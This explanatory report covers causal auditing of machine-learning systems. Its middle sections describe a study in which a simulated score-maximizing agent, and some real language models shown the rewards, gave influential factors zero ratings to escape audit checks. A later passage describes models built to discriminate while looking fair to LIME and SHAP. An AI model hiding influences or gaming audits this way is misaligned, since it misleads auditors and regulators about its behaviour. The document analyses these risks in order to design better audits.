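*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) builds this kind of check into fairness audits. It recalculates the effect for a range of confounding strengths and compares each result with a compliance threshold. In one test case, the lower end of the interval was still about 0.21 under the strongest confounding tried, well above the threshold of 0.05. A single estimate would not have shown how robust the finding of non-compliance was to confounding.

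### Checking a model's own account

Language models can also report which parts of a question, or factors, influenced their answers. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested such reports by changing the factors and asking again. The study used five models and 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered a problem and rated every factor's influence from 0 to 1. The researchers then made three changes to each factor, one at a time, and recorded how often the answer changed. The test took about 70,000 queries.

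A report's score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the model's ratings and the measured influence, so a perfect report scores 1.

| Benchmark | Factors | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Numbers in the problem | 0.965 |
| HotpotQA (reading) | Ten paragraphs | 0.783 |
| BBQ (social bias) | Identity, behaviour, context, qualifications, wording | 0.709 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | Pieces of evidence | 0.458 |

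Some of these scores look better than they are. Each HotpotQA problem has two relevant paragraphs and eight distractors. If only the relevant paragraphs affect the answer, a model that rates all ten at zero scores 0.8, which is higher than the actual average score.

In one BBQ problem, Helen did badly on the mathematics questions in an interview and John did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at mathematics and gave gender a rating of 0, but changing the gender information changed the answer. The rating was therefore wrong by the study's measure, but this doesn't show that the model was prejudiced. The study swaps identity details between the two people, so a model that only followed the interview results would also name the other person after the swap.

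The researchers were mainly concerned with audits that can check only some factors. Checking the factors the model rates highest rewards a model for giving influential factors low ratings. Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time. An accurate rating of 0.5 loses an average of 0.083 points when checked, because three trials give a noisy measurement. A rating of 0 avoids the check and loses nothing.

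Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy for a simulated agent whose only goal was to maximize its score. When the chance of a check was proportional to the rating, the agent hid 36.9% of all factors by rating them zero. It rated the other 63.1% correctly, but most of those probably had no influence to hide. Reserving 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the ratings made about 98% of the ratings truthful, without increasing the total number of checks.

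Real models also switched between hiding and honesty when the researchers showed them the expected reward for each option. They switched much less when they saw only a description of the rules, so the study is better evidence of a risk than of what current models do unprompted. Changing one factor at a time misses factors that matter only in combination. The measured influence of a factor also varied with how the researchers changed it.

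### The ten-item checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist for studies that report attribution scores.

| Item | What to report | Help against causal misreading |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model, its training and the output explained | Some: identifies the output as the model's |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed | Little |
| R3 | The baseline | Yes: shows what the score compares |
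| R4 | The value function or method of altering inputs | Yes: shows what an unknown input means |
| R5 | The path or sampling design | Little |
| R6 | Which mathematical properties the method has | Little |
| R7 | Approximation error and randomness | Little |
| R8 | Tests that scores depend on the model and data | Little |
| R9 | Measures of faithfulness and stability | Little |
| R10 | Known failures that may apply | Yes, if the authors include causal misreading |

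For the loan applicant, an audit that followed R3 would show that the gap's score compares the applicant with a population in which one person in five has a gap. If it also followed R4, it would show whether the score is the marginal 0.4 or the conditional 1.0.

R10 comes closest to a warning, because it refers to a list of failures that includes causal misinterpretation. The remedy given there is to use causal Shapley values with a causal diagram. But in the loan example, the causal Shapley value was 1.2 and the total effect was 2.5, so an auditor who followed this advice could still report the wrong number.

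The checklist has no item for stating the type of causal claim or providing a diagram. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with a credit-risk model. Under R10, they note that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated, but they do not warn against reading the scores as effects. A lender could complete all ten items and still tell applicants that the scores show what to change. An audit report should therefore also give the type of causal claim, the test behind it and any diagram it relies on.

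### Objections

The prompt investigations cost about $1 to $2 each, so cost is a weak objection to testing a few specific claims. It is a stronger objection to testing every combination of many features. Collecting data for a total effect can also cost much more than querying a model.

Limited access is often a more serious obstacle. Past decisions alone left several surrogates of the lender's formula equally plausible, but permission to submit test cases lets an auditor distinguish between them without seeing the formula. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* needs only this kind of access to test whether a system's use of proxies changed a particular hiring decision. It does not require a causal model of the applicants because it tests only the system.

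To support a claim about what information a model uses internally, an auditor also needs access to the model's activations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that even with this access, a test that finds no effect may have missed the form in which the information is stored or the component that holds it. The auditor should therefore report only that the edits they tried had no effect.

Test cases can also be unrealistic, like the mixtures behind marginal Shapley values. The direct-effect query f(0, 3) matches nobody in the lender's records, and a complex model may behave strangely on such a case, perhaps even by design. Sarpong and Commey describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on realistic data but looked fair on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. An auditor can reduce the risk by making small changes to real files. The total-effect query f(0,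 5) avoids the problem because it matches many applicants, but it relies on the diagram.

Applicants cannot change some circumstances, such as their age or a past employment gap. Westreich and Greenland raised a similar problem with the direct effect of age on stroke. A regulator may still need to know whether the age entered on a form affects the score. An auditor can find out by changing the entry, but should not present the result as advice to applicants. A prominent warning, like the one that made Tom's advisers more cautious, could help prevent people from reading it that way.

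### What attribution scores are still good for

Attribution scores can reveal errors that accuracy figures don't show, even when the scores don't measure causal effects. Suppose the number of calls from debt collectors has the highest score in a model that predicts loan default. Those calls usually follow missed payments, so the training data may contain information from after the default. The auditor can check the dates and retrain the model without that column.

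Scores can also help an auditor choose what to test, but they are an unreliable guide on their own. In experiments on trained neural networks, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were usually close to random guessing at identifying which features a model was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but not on images.

An auditor with 200 inputs and time to test 50 could therefore choose 40 by their scores and 10 at random from the rest. Like the reserved checks in the factor study, the random tests give the auditor a chance of finding an input that matters despite its low score.
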